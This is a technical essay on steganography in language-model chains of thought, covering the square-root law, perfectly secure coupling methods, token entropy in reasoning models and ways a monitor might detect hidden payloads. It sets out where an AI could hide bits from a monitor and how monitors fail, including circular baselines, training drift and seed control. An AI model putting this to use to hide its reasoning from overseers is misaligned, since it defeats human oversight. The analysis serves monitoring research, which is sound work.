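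If the sender also has signal B, it can use A and B equally often. A plus reading then appears with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as in silence, so the readings look like noise to a monitor without the key. The receiver knows which sequences of A and B stand for which messages and gets 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits per moment, where h(0.1) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. This adds up to about 531,000 bits over a million moments, roughly 4,000 times as many as with signal A alone.

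Each signal is detectable on its own, but their traces cancel. The same could happen in the text example if the hider's bits favoured "however" in some positions and "but" in an equal number of others, and the key determined which positions favoured which word. A square-root law therefore holds only if the hider's method of making single changes has imperfections that the hider cannot cancel out.

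In a third case, the sender can hide nothing because every signal can produce readings that never occur when the sender is silent. A single such reading exposes the sender, just as a forbidden pair of words does in text. Wang and colleagues mention the binary erasure channel as an example, which sometimes loses symbols but never changes one into another.

These results do not automatically apply to text. As Wang and colleagues point out, a steganographer sees the cover before altering it, whereas a radio sender must choose its signal before the noise arrives.

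*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) argues that earlier work largely treated the mixture condition as a curiosity, and asks which channels satisfy it. If the meter has only two readings, each signal can be placed on a line according to its probability of producing a plus. Silence is a mixture of the other signals if its point lies between theirs. Among any three points on a line, one lies between the other two or coincides with one of them. A sender with at least three signals can therefore always meet the condition if it can choose which one counts as silence. With more possible readings, the points lie in a space of more dimensions and the condition is harder to meet, but extra signals make it easier.

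### Uncertainty that restores a constant rate

ZivariFard and colleagues list four other cases in which a covert payload can grow in proportion to n. In each, either the monitor is less certain what it would observe when nothing is hidden, or the sender has more ways to imitate that.

If the monitor is uncertain about its own noise level, silence looks like a mixture of several noise levels, and a weak signal may fit within that mixture. Authors with different habits create a similar uncertainty in text. A friendly jammer can create it deliberately by varying its power, so that the monitor cannot tell whether a louder moment comes from the jammer or the sender. Side information helps in a different way. A sender that knows something about the channel's state in advance can adapt its signal so that the two together look normal. For example, it could send a plus where it knows that the channel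 favours minus. A second transmitter that cooperates with the first can also help, because together they can produce combinations that neither could produce alone.

How much a sender gains from the monitor's uncertainty depends on how we measure detection. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) criticises an earlier analysis for assuming that the noise always takes the value that is worst for the monitor, and instead averages over the possible noise levels. Suppose the noise can be up to one decibel above or below its nominal level, and the sender wants α + β to be at least 0.9. By the paper's formula, the signal can reach the monitor with just under 4% of the nominal noise power, whereas the earlier analysis allowed 46%. If the receiver is as far from the sender as the monitor is and has the nominal noise, the rate is about 0.027 bits per transmission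 instead of 0.28. This rate is still constant, so a million transmissions carry about 27,000 bits, but it falls to zero as the sender demands stricter secrecy.

Noise that the monitor cannot remove is not the same as noise of unknown strength. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026), the covert signal lies on top of a public one. The monitor uses everything it can find out to subtract the public signal, and then tests what is left. If it knows the variance of the remainder, which the analysis takes to be Gaussian, the payload is

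(σ₀² / (σ_B² ln 2)) √(δn) bits

Here σ₀² is the variance of the remainder when the sender is silent, and σ_B² is the variance of the receiver's noise. If the two are equal and δ is 0.02, a million transmissions can carry about 204 bits. If the monitor subtracts the public signal so badly that σ₀² doubles, they can carry about 408. Poor prediction therefore increases the number of hidden bits by a constant factor, as long as the monitor has the correct value of σ₀². Ahmadi and colleagues exclude the case in which the monitor lacks an exact value for σ₀², where the number of hidden bits can grow linearly with the number of transmissions.

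*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) studies a model in which noise flips some of the bits that the sender transmits. The sender and receiver have no shared key, but the monitor's reception is noisier than the receiver's. The payload grows like √n if everyone knows the noise levels exactly, but it can grow in proportion to n if they know only the ranges the levels come from.

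Che and colleagues advise taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", because other well-founded models of steganography give √n·log n or linear growth. They attribute the difference to "a disagreement as to what comprises 'realistic' steganographic algorithms". The table shows which conditions lead to each kind of growth.

| Condition | Growth of the undetected payload |
|---|---|
| Independent changes create patterns that never occur in clean text | None |
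| The key has a fixed length and the monitor can try every key (Ker's 2009 setting) | None beyond a limit set by the key |
| Independent changes leave a fixed trace in a cover that forgets exponentially, and the monitor knows the cover distribution | √n |
| A sender hides in noise, and no mixture of its signals reproduces silence | √n |
| The monitor cannot remove all the noise but knows the variance of what remains | √n, with a larger constant |
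| Changes leave a fixed trace, the choice of positions also carries information, and the receiver gets an exact copy | √n·log n |
| A mixture of signals reproduces silence exactly | Linear |
| The monitor's uncertainty about what is normal does not shrink as the text grows | Linear |
| The hider observes as much clean text as it writes and keeps improving its imitation | Linear |
| The hider reproduces the cover distribution exactly | Linear, up to the entropy of the cover |

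## Do chains of thought meet these assumptions?

Filler's proof requires a cover in which the influence of earlier parts on later ones decays exponentially, and ordinary text doesn't meet this requirement. The statistics of a language model's text also tend to change as the text goes on, and the sampling software often excludes many words. The law is more robust to some of these violations than the proof suggests.

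### How far back text remembers

Around 1950, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. They guessed better the more of the preceding text they saw, but Shannon thought the improvement levelled off after about 100 letters. When Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's data in 1990, he saw a dozen data points on "a straightish line" and conjectured that the total entropy of n characters grows roughly like √n, as Dębowski recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011). The entropy per character would then keep falling toward zero as the text gets longer.

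Dębowski has mostly studied a weaker form of the conjecture, which concerns the information that two neighbouring blocks of n characters share. If H(n) is the total entropy of n characters, the blocks share

I(n) = 2H(n) − H(2n)

Suppose H(n) = hn + An^β, where h is a constant number of bits per character and β lies between 0 and 1. The terms in h cancel in I(n) = 2H(n) − H(2n), which leaves I(n) = A(2 − 2^β)n^β. Hilberg's original guess therefore implies that the shared information grows as a power law. *L²M* (2025) points out that power-law growth does not imply Hilberg's guess, because H(n) may also contain a linear term.

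In a first-order Markov chain, two neighbouring blocks can never share more information than the entropy of one symbol. According to *Hilberg Exponents* (2014), the shared information grows like log n if the source has a fixed number of unknown parameters. The author with an unknown habit in the previous section is a source of this kind. If the shared information grows as a power law, the source is neither a first-order Markov chain nor a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters.

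For a long time nobody could test this well. In *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law*, Dębowski had "no clear idea" how to verify it. Estimates from standard file compression helped little because they grew roughly like a power law even for sources with few parameters.

Language models are much better predictors. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) had four open models predict blocks of text from 500 books and 500 scientific documents, with and without the preceding block. The estimated information shared by neighbouring blocks grew as a power of block length, with exponents between 0.60 and 0.66 for the books and between 0.56 and 0.63 for the scientific documents. This growth didn't level off over three orders of magnitude in length. With an exponent of 0.6, blocks ten times as long share about four times as much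 information. The gain in prediction is only a proxy for shared information, but models from two families agreed closely.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how much information single characters in web pages carry about each other. At large distances d, this information fell like d^(−0.12), so characters ten times as far apart still shared about three quarters as much. The power law held over at least a hundredfold range of distances, although the information fell more abruptly in Wikipedia articles beyond about 1,000 characters. These measurements contradict exponential forgetting, under which every extra character of distance would shrink the information by at least a constant factor.

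However, words far apart need not influence each other directly. Scheibner and colleagues mention that a hidden variable, such as a topic, may affect the whole text, and that a reader may estimate it better as the text goes on. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) similarly attributes the slow fall in entropy to uncertainty about a hidden grammar. Dębowski's *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) explains that in Santa Fe processes, artificial sources he constructed, two blocks share a power-law amount of information mainly because both reveal which source produced them. Such sources resemble the unknown author, whose habits can mask a hider's changes however long the text is.

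These measurements all come from human writing, and chains of thought may differ because they mix prose with algebra and code. Lufkin and colleagues found no simple power law in computer code or in proofs written in the formal language Lean. In code, the benefit of doubling the context stayed flat until the context reached about 1,000 characters, then declined.

The evidence on stationarity also differs between human and model text. In the books and scientific documents, the results were nearly the same a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. But Yang, Li and Holtzman note in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) that text generation by language models is neither stationary nor ergodic (a source is ergodic if one long text from it shows the statistics of the whole source). They found that models usually become more predictable as they write.

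### Can the law do without forgetting?

Filler uses exponential forgetting to show that the monitor's counts vary only like √n in clean text, but in web text they vary much more. The exponent of 0.12 implies that correlations between characters fall only like d^(−0.06) with distance d, because the mutual information between two weakly related characters is proportional to the square of their correlation. Summed over a text of n characters, these correlations make the random variation in a character's count grow roughly like n^0.97. This is an inference from the measured exponent, and most of the variation probably comes from differences between web pages. A monitor that only counts characters would miss a hider whose changes grow almost in proportion to the length of the text.

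A monitor can do better if it predicts each token from everything before it and looks only at the prediction errors. Suppose a model that is hiding nothing would write token x at step t with probability p_t(x), given the text so far. A hider writes the text in order. At each step, with probability γ, it draws the token from a distribution of its own, q_t(x). If the key scatters these steps independently and the hidden bits look random, the relative entropies of the steps simply add up, however long the text's memory is:

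D(P_C‖P_S) ≈ ½γ² Σ E[χ_t²], where χ_t² = Σ [q_t(x) − p_t(x)]² / p_t(x)

The first sum runs over the n steps, E is the average over clean texts, and the second sum runs over the possible tokens. For a choice between two words, χ_t² is the Fisher information per symbol from the worked example. As long as it stays below a fixed limit, a hider can replace about √n tokens within a fixed budget.

To catch a hider that replaces more tokens, the monitor adds up q_t(x)/p_t(x) − 1 over the tokens that appear. In clean text, each term averages zero whatever came before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and the standard deviation of their sum grows only as √n. Replaced tokens shift the sum in proportion to nγ. If the hider's trace stays roughly the same size and the monitor knows the probability of every token, the square-root law therefore seems to need neither exponential forgetting nor stationarity.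 This argument follows from the chain rule for relative entropy and is not part of Filler's theorem, and it makes the law depend heavily on what the monitor knows.

### Most tokens leave nothing to choose

The n in the law counts the places where the hider could plausibly have written something else. A chain of thought has far fewer such places than tokens.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, solve AIME mathematics competition problems. They computed the entropy of the model's choice at each of over a million tokens. It was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. If the unit is the nat, as is usual in machine learning, 0.01 is about the entropy of a choice between two words with odds of 800 to 1, and 0.672 is a little less than the entropy of a coin toss. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large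 Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise found that the most predictable 60% of tokens in reasoning text contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

Yang and colleagues express the average entropy as a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. On science and mathematics questions, it was 1.23 for two Llama models trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This is about 0.3 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 3,000 bits. Even a perfectly secure method could hide no more than that in them. The sampling settings favoured likely tokens, which lowers the figure. All of these are open models from 2025, and no comparable measurements seem to be public for the leading models of late 2026.

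A hider could use the predictable tokens too, but it would gain little. Suppose the model writes a certain token with probability 0.999, and the hider replaces it with an even choice between that token and another. Each replacement carries one bit, but χ² is about 249, so the root rate is only 0.06. In the worked example, χ² is 0.64 and the root rate is 0.59.

If only a fifth of the tokens offer a real choice, the useful length is n/5, and the payload falls by a factor of √5. The hider in the worked example could then hide about 5 bits undetected in 10,000 tokens, instead of 12, and about 52 bits in a million tokens, instead of 117. These figures are based on each of those tokens being an even choice between two words, which is not true of real text.

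It also matters whether the choices at open places affect the reasoning. In the Qwen3 text, the words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Wang, Yu and colleagues call such tokens forks because they determine the direction of the reasoning. A hider that picks forks to suit its message may spoil the calculation. But *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives "company" and "company's" as an example of a high-entropy choice that hardly affects the meaning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used to plan the solution, while many of the rest vary only the phrasing or the details of a calculation. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about what high-entropy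 tokens do. If most open places affect only the phrasing, a hider can use them without disturbing the reasoning.

The useful length may also grow more slowly than the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a model writes, even when it is continuing a random string. The factor rises again when something unexpected enters the text, such as a message that part of a plan has failed. An agent that keeps receiving tool results may therefore have more open places than a model that reasons without interruption, though nobody seems to have measured this over a long run.

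In the extreme case, Hilberg's original conjecture would also hold for model output, and the total entropy of a chain of thought would grow only like √n. The payload of a perfectly secure hider would then grow like √n too, instead of in proportion to n. This square root would arise because each token becomes more predictable as the preceding text gets longer, which is unrelated to the central limit theorem. Measurements do not establish the conjecture. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropy rate of web text kept falling without a plateau, but much more slowly than Hilberg's formula predicts, while that of poetry did seem to reach a plateau.

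### Words that the sampler rules out

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, but the software that draws the next token often discards the unlikely ones. In nucleus sampling, a common method, the software keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set level, such as 0.9. It then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

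Suppose a model gives "but" a probability of 0.55, "however" 0.37 and "yet" 0.05, with 0.03 left for everything else. With truncation at 0.9, the software keeps only "but" and "however", with new probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. Without truncation, "yet" would appear about one time in twenty and attract no attention. Because truncated sampling never produces "yet" here in clean text, a single "yet" would reveal the hider.

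This violates Filler's condition that any symbol can follow any other, and it has the same effect as the forbidden repeats in the previous section. If 5% of the tokens the hider chooses fall outside the permitted set, it can replace only 0.4 tokens per text on average within a budget of 0.02 nats, however long the text is.

A hider can avoid this by choosing only permitted tokens. When the hider is the model itself, the software enforces this by truncating the model's probabilities. But the model can still make "yet" permissible by raising that word's probability. To notice, the monitor would need to know which tokens a model that hides nothing would have been allowed to write at that point. If the monitor's reference were slightly inaccurate, it would also find forbidden tokens in text that hides nothing.

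### Which text counts as clean?

So far we have taken the cover distribution as given. The monitor of a chain of thought has to choose one, and each candidate has its own problem.

Reasoning models write differently from people, so human writing is a poor baseline for their chains of thought, even though it suits a hider that imitates people. A monitor that used this baseline would find every chain of thought suspicious. Yang and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to be helpful and safe. The further training cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

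An earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before the training that might have taught it to hide information, is a closer match. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in the base and trained models, and about 87% were the same. But the training mainly changed the entropy at these positions, which are also where a model would hide information.

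Even slight drift can obscure a hider's trace. Suppose ordinary training makes a model choose "however" over "but" 51% of the time instead of 50%. A million choices then contain 10,000 extra uses of "however", or 20 standard deviations. In the worked example, the hider that keeps to its budget adds only 100. A monitor that relies on the old checkpoint will almost certainly detect a change, but it cannot tell whether a payload or ordinary training caused it. Longer transcripts make the change easier to detect without revealing its cause.

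The model's current output has no such drift, but it may already contain payloads. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as circular, because a developer needs a distribution of benign reasoning traces to identify which traces are benign, but must already know which are benign to build it. Using another model's distribution may not help, because normal reasoning varies substantially between models and training procedures. They conclude that the classical methods do not apply to reasoning traces and propose measuring how much more a text helps a reader who can decode it than one who cannot.

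The circularity is less severe if a developer can assume that the model hides something only in certain situations, because transcripts from other situations could then serve as the reference. But those transcripts would have to resemble the suspicious ones in subject and style, and the assumption is hard to check.

Without a reliable reference, monitors often judge a text by whether it looks strange. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 with unusual wording and say it is unclear whether this is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. They point out that odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training, and that text with a payload can look entirely normal. Strange wording is therefore weak evidence of a payload, especially since nobody knows how often training produces it by accident.

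### What exact probabilities add

A monitor that sees only text has to estimate what is normal from other texts. A developer with the model's weights, the full prompt and the sampling settings can compute the probability of every token given its context. The argument for a square-root law without forgetting works only if the monitor can compute these probabilities.

The surprise of a token is −ln of its probability, and the entropy at a step is the average surprise the model expects there. Yang and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work showing that, in a long text from the model's own sampler, the average surprise per token is almost always close to the average entropy per token. This gives a simple check on whether a text came from that sampler. The theorem does not require stationarity or ergodicity. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between the two averages shrank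 as the outputs became longer.

If another program replaces some of the model's tokens with less likely ones, the average surprise rises above the average entropy, and this check can detect the change. But if the model itself hides the information, its probabilities already reflect the hiding. In the soup recipe example, a model given the information that the lamp is on assigns "onions" a high probability. A monitor that runs the same model with the same instructions computes the same probability, so the word has low surprise.

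To see the trace, the monitor would have to run the model without the information about the lamp and find that "carrots" becomes more likely. That change would be suspicious in a recipe, but it is much weaker evidence in a chain of thought, where nearly every word legitimately depends on the instructions and earlier results. A monitor with exact probabilities therefore knows how likely the model is to write each word, but is still uncertain about what an honest model would write.

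### A test on tweets

At least one study has tested the square-root law on text. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Hashing, Pooling and Coding*, Wilson (2016) studied a program that hides bits by paraphrasing tweets. He grouped the tweets into batches of 20 to 200, simulated ideal coding, and trained a detector to recognise batches containing hidden bits.

The detector became more accurate in larger batches when the payload was proportional to the number of tweets N, and less accurate when the payload was constant. When the payload was proportional to √N, accuracy stayed about the same. Wilson had expected the slight fall that did occur, because ideal coding should allow a payload of √N·log N. As batches grew from 20 to 200 tweets, the largest √N payload rose from about 18 bits to 57, and the largest proportional payload rose from 16 to 160. Wilson and Ker also reported the square-root law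 in *Avoiding detection on twitter* (2016).

We can learn little from the experiment about memory within a long text, because each batch consists of short, separate messages. People wrote the originals, so Wilson also had clean tweets to train the detector on. No similar test seems to exist for text written by a language model. An experimenter could run one by adding payloads of known size to a model's chains of thought and comparing the altered versions with the originals. Any payload already in the originals would be part of the background in both sets, but the result would apply only to the hiding method the experimenter chose.

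## Can text from a language model carry hidden bits at a constant rate?

The square-root law does not restrict a hider that reproduces the cover distribution exactly. Its texts contain no statistical evidence of a payload, so it can keep hiding bits at a constant rate as the text gets longer. In his 2010 talk, Ker accepted that such methods exist in theory but asked whether anyone could realistically know the exact distribution of the covers. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs, but a language model computes the distribution of its own output one token at a time.

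### The entropy ceiling

Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, worked out the capacity for covers made of independent symbols. If the monitor only reads and the hider may write anything, the largest perfectly secure payload per symbol is the entropy of a symbol. The limit is lower for a hider that has to stay close to an existing cover. For example, if the cover is a series of fair coin flips and the hider may change at most 10% of them, the limit is 0.47 bits per flip, which is still a constant rate. A model that writes its text from scratch has no existing cover to stay close to, so its limit is the full entropy.

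Wang and Moulin also warn about a weaker definition that Cachin proposed for long texts, under which a method counts as perfectly secure if the relative entropy per symbol goes to zero. A hider that replaces n^(3/4) bits, as in the proof of the square-root law, meets this definition. Its relative entropy per symbol shrinks, but the total grows like √n, so the monitor almost always catches the hider in a long enough text. A constant rate is safe at every length only if the total relative entropy stays bounded.

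*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extends the capacity result to covers in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The payload per symbol again approaches the entropy, and the hider only needs to know what that number is.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, removed the restriction on the cover. They start with a message scrambled with a key so that it looks like random bits. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution whose marginals are those two distributions. They first prove that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling of the scrambled message with the cover distribution.

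Suppose a model that hides nothing writes "but" with probability 0.6 and "however" with probability 0.4, and the scrambled message is a single random bit. The table shows two couplings.

| Scrambled bit | Coupling A: "but" | Coupling A: "however" | Coupling B: "but" | Coupling B: "however" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

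A monitor without the key sees only the totals, which are the same as in clean text. In coupling A the word is unrelated to the bit, so the receiver learns nothing. In coupling B the word "however" always means 1, and "but" usually means 0. The information the receiver gets is

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

where X is the scrambled message and S is the text. Perfect security fixes H(S) at the entropy of the cover, and H(X) is fixed too. The payload is therefore largest when the joint entropy H(X, S) is smallest, which is the second theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. For coupling B the formula gives 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 = 0.61 bits. That is less than the 0.97 bits of entropy in the choice, but most of the loss comes from treating one word on its own, and over a long text a hider can get close to the full entropy.

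If a chain of thought has 0.5 bits of entropy per token, 10,000 tokens can hold up to 5,000 hidden bits, about as much as a short paragraph of ordinary writing. The next table compares this maximum with how much the hider in the worked example can hide, staying within a limit of 0.02 nats and with two equally likely words to choose from at each token.

| Tokens | Ceiling under perfect security | Payload under the square-root law |
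|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 bits | 12 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 bits | 117 bits |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000,000 bits | 1,172 bits |

The comparison favours the square-root hider, because most tokens in real reasoning text offer no such choice. Even so, the perfect hider can hide more than 4,000 times as many bits in a million tokens.

### Sampling a cover and knowing its distribution

Long before language models, cryptographers found a way to hide messages without knowing the distribution of innocent communication. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) assumes only that the sender can draw samples from that distribution, given everything sent so far. It also replaces perfect security with a weaker, computational version, in which messages with hidden content may differ statistically from innocent ones, but no monitor with realistic computing power can detect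 the difference. As before, the monitor knows everything except the key, and here it may even choose the hidden message.

They prove that secure steganography is possible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and ordinary encryption with short keys also depends on them. In the journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) show that one-way functions and the ability to sample are also necessary. The payload grows in proportion to the number of messages sent, as long as the sender continues to have real alternatives for what to send.

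Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) proved in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that a sender who knows nothing about the covers beyond their entropy needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the rate, on the order of 2^w for w hidden bits per cover. Someone hiding ten bits in each photograph of a city would have to take roughly a thousand photographs for every one sent. For twenty bits, it would be roughly a million. They conclude that any large improvement has to come from knowing more about the covers.

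A language model supplies that knowledge, so a hider with access to its token probabilities can match them without collecting samples.

Whether that is enough depends on what the monitor expects to read. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, use the triangle inequality for total variation distance to split the detectable difference into two parts: the distance between the model's text and the channel's normal text, and the distance between the model's text with and without a payload. Someone who passes off model output as personal email can reduce the second part to zero and still be caught because of the first. In a chain of thought, the first part is zero because the monitor expects text from that model. A chain of thought comes closer to what the theorems assume than any other cover in this literature.

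### How close existing systems come

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on models of speech and images. The relative entropy per token was about as small as the computer's rounding errors, while for three earlier methods it was many orders of magnitude larger. Yan and Murawaki report that their method uses about 100% of the available entropy. Recent work on capacity has mostly tried to increase this share, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) puts such work in a separate category from methods for finding more places to hide information.

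None of these methods can hide more bits than the entropy of the text allows. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, write that the low entropy of large language models severely limits how much can be hidden. In an example from Yan and Murawaki, the model gives "coli" a probability of 99.5% after "Escherichia". An older coding method that ignores this probability would write "coli" only half the time. That one word would add about 0.66 nats of relative entropy, 33 times the budget in the worked example.

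In all these systems, a separate program uses the language model to hide the message. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) instead adds a few layers to a frozen language model and trains them to approximate the best possible coupling, so that the network itself hides the message. This system, MEC-LLM, hides random 128-bit messages at about 1.8 bits per token, so each message takes about 71 tokens.

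The receiver gets 12.8% of those bits wrong. If the errors are independent, each bit sent carries at most 0.45 bits of information, and the payload is closer to 0.8 bits per token. That still exceeds the entropy of about 0.3 bits per token that Yang and colleagues measured in the reasoning of two open models. A system like MEC-LLM could not sustain this rate in such text without changing the text's distribution.

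MEC-LLM is not perfectly secure either. A classifier that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.62, meaning it scored a random text with a payload above a random clean one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One short text gives only weak evidence, but a monitor can combine the scores from many texts. If the scores are roughly normal and the texts independent, combining 30 texts, or about 2,100 tokens, would raise the AUC to about 0.95. As the square-root law predicts, a monitor eventually catches a nearly perfect hider that keeps to a constant rate.

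### Key, context and arithmetic

Anwar and colleagues describe a chain of thought that carries a payload as a function of the context, the payload, a key shared by sender and receiver, and an independent source of randomness. A person running a language model on a private computer controls all four, unlike a model writing its own chain of thought.

The sender and receiver both need all the text written so far, because the cover distribution at each step depends on it. A model has its own earlier text in full unless the software shortens or summarises it. Two models with different instructions would compute different probabilities for the same text, so the receiver might decode the message incorrectly.

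The key is a harder requirement to meet. Intermediate results are not random, so a monitor that can work one out independently can check whether the choice of words correlates with it. If the model writes "however" whenever the lamp is on, its words may have normal frequencies overall and still reveal the code. Scrambling the message with a key prevents this by making it look random. A short key is enough against a monitor with realistic computing power, but the model would then have to compute a cryptographic function internally, with a key in its weights that the developer cannot find. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle et al., 2026) concludes that security cannot rest on the monitor not knowing the prompt, so secret instructions would not replace the key.

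The calculations are also demanding. Finding the best coupling exactly is NP-hard, although fast approximations come within one bit of it. In tests by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the most efficient setting took about ten times as long as running GPT-2, and a less efficient one took about a tenth as long. A model that did these calculations in its own layers would have to do them alongside its reasoning. MEC-LLM shows that added layers can learn an approximation, with the error rate given above.

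Finally, computers round probabilities. Yan and Murawaki give an example in which a 16-bit message divides the range of possibilities into 65,536 equal parts. A token with a probability of 0.65 should get 42,598.4 parts but gets 42,599. The relative entropy from this error is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so it would take about a hundred million such choices to use up a budget of 0.02 nats. An agent that works for a week can make more choices than that. Some methods also accumulate larger errors because they divide the range repeatedly into smaller parts.

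Rounding can also make rare tokens disappear. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites work that detects supposedly secure methods through this "low-probability vanishing". Suppose clean text contains one of these tokens on average once every 10,000 tokens, and the hider's text never does. A monitor that flags every text without one catches all texts with a payload. It also flags 37% of clean texts that are 10,000 tokens long, but only about 0.005% of those that are 100,000 tokens long. This test fails if the sampling software truncates the distribution, because clean text then lacks the rare tokens too.

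### Who chooses the tokens

A language model produces logits, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities. The serving software, not the model, then draws each token at random from those probabilities. The model receives the chosen token only as input for the next step.

The high-capacity methods take over this step. Pang and Bai describe theirs as a direct replacement for the model's random sampling module. Their method in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* no longer needs the model's probabilities, but it still needs to set the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Mächtle et al. find that controlling the seed alone can hide about 32 bits per run. That amount doesn't grow with the length of the text.

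These results mainly concern people who operate a model, such as an employee with access to the serving software. A model in normal use has no such access. It cannot discard a sampled word and draw again, as Hopper and colleagues' sender can, because the word is already in the transcript. But an agent that runs other models may be able to set their seeds or supply the code that samples from them. A developer can prevent the agent from controlling the seeds and sampling code, or at least log them.

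### The missing entropy

A model that doesn't control the draws can still influence them by making the word it wants more probable. In coupling B, the model would give "but" a probability of 1 when the scrambled bit is 0, and "however" a probability of 0.8 when the bit is 1. Averaged over both cases, the text has the same distribution as clean text, so a monitor that sees only the words can't distinguish the two.

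A monitor with access to the logits can detect the hiding, because it lowers the entropy of the model's choice. For a model that hides nothing, that entropy is 0.97 bits. For the hiding model, it is 0 when the hidden bit is 0 and 0.72 bits when the hidden bit is 1, which averages to 0.36 bits. The difference of 0.61 bits is the amount of hidden information the choice carries.

The same accounting holds for a whole text. Let p_t be the probabilities that the model actually computes at step t, with everything it knows about the payload and the key. The total entropy of the text has two sources: the payload and key, which the model supplies, and the random draws, which the software supplies. Under perfect security the total equals that of clean text, so

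Σ E[H(p_t)] ≤ H(P_C) − payload

On average, every hidden bit therefore removes at least one bit of entropy from the model's own probabilities. The model cannot make up for this by being more random elsewhere, because that would change the distribution of the text. If it hid the full 5,000 bits in 10,000 tokens, its probabilities would determine every token, and the software's random sampling would have no effect. The monitor could detect this without the logits by running the model again from the same context with other seeds, because it would get the same text every time.

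Smaller payloads are harder to detect. Suppose the entropy at each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits. The total for 10,000 tokens then has a standard deviation of 80 bits across clean texts, so a shortfall of 500 bits would stand out but one of 12 bits would not. This variation grows like √n, and so does the largest payload that could go undetected. Even with perfectly secure text, a model could therefore hide only a payload that grows like √n if it doesn't control the draws and the monitor knows how much entropy to expect. This follows from the inequality under the stated assumptions, but nobody seems to have tested it on chains of thought.

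Detection is again limited by how well the monitor knows the entropy of clean transcripts. Some problems leave a model more choice than others, so entropy differs between clean transcripts by much more than independent variation would produce. An earlier checkpoint is an imperfect reference here too, because ordinary training also lowers entropy.

In the MEC-LLM study, a classifier that used the full logits reached an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.62 from the text alone. Low entropy could explain this, because the 1.8 hidden bits per token have to be taken from the entropy of the model's output. But the study doesn't report which feature the classifier used, and the added layers may have distorted the logits in other ways. The classifier was also trained on examples from the system it was supposed to detect, which a developer looking for an unknown code would not have.

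A model's activations may also contain traces. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on activations from a model's later layers recovered the secret better in models fine-tuned to hide it than in the original models. Such tests require access to the activations, so developers can run them on their own models, but someone who has only the finished text can't.

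### Greedy decoding

The software can also always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, which is known as greedy decoding. Only one text is then possible for given weights and a given prompt, so the cover has zero entropy and no bits can be hidden with perfect security. This violates the condition Hopper and colleagues place on every channel, that innocent messages must always have probable alternatives.

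A monitor with a trusted copy of the model can replay the run by feeding the copy the actual text and checking at each step whether the next token is the one the copy would have chosen. Using the actual text keeps one difference from changing everything after it. Rounding can reverse the order of two almost equally probable tokens, so a few mismatches at near ties are weak evidence of tampering, but a mismatch where the trusted copy is nearly certain is strong evidence that something has interfered with the text.

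This check also works with random sampling, which gives more varied text than greedy decoding, if the developer sets and records the seed. The weights, the prompt and the seed then fully determine the text, so a replay will expose software that chose other tokens.

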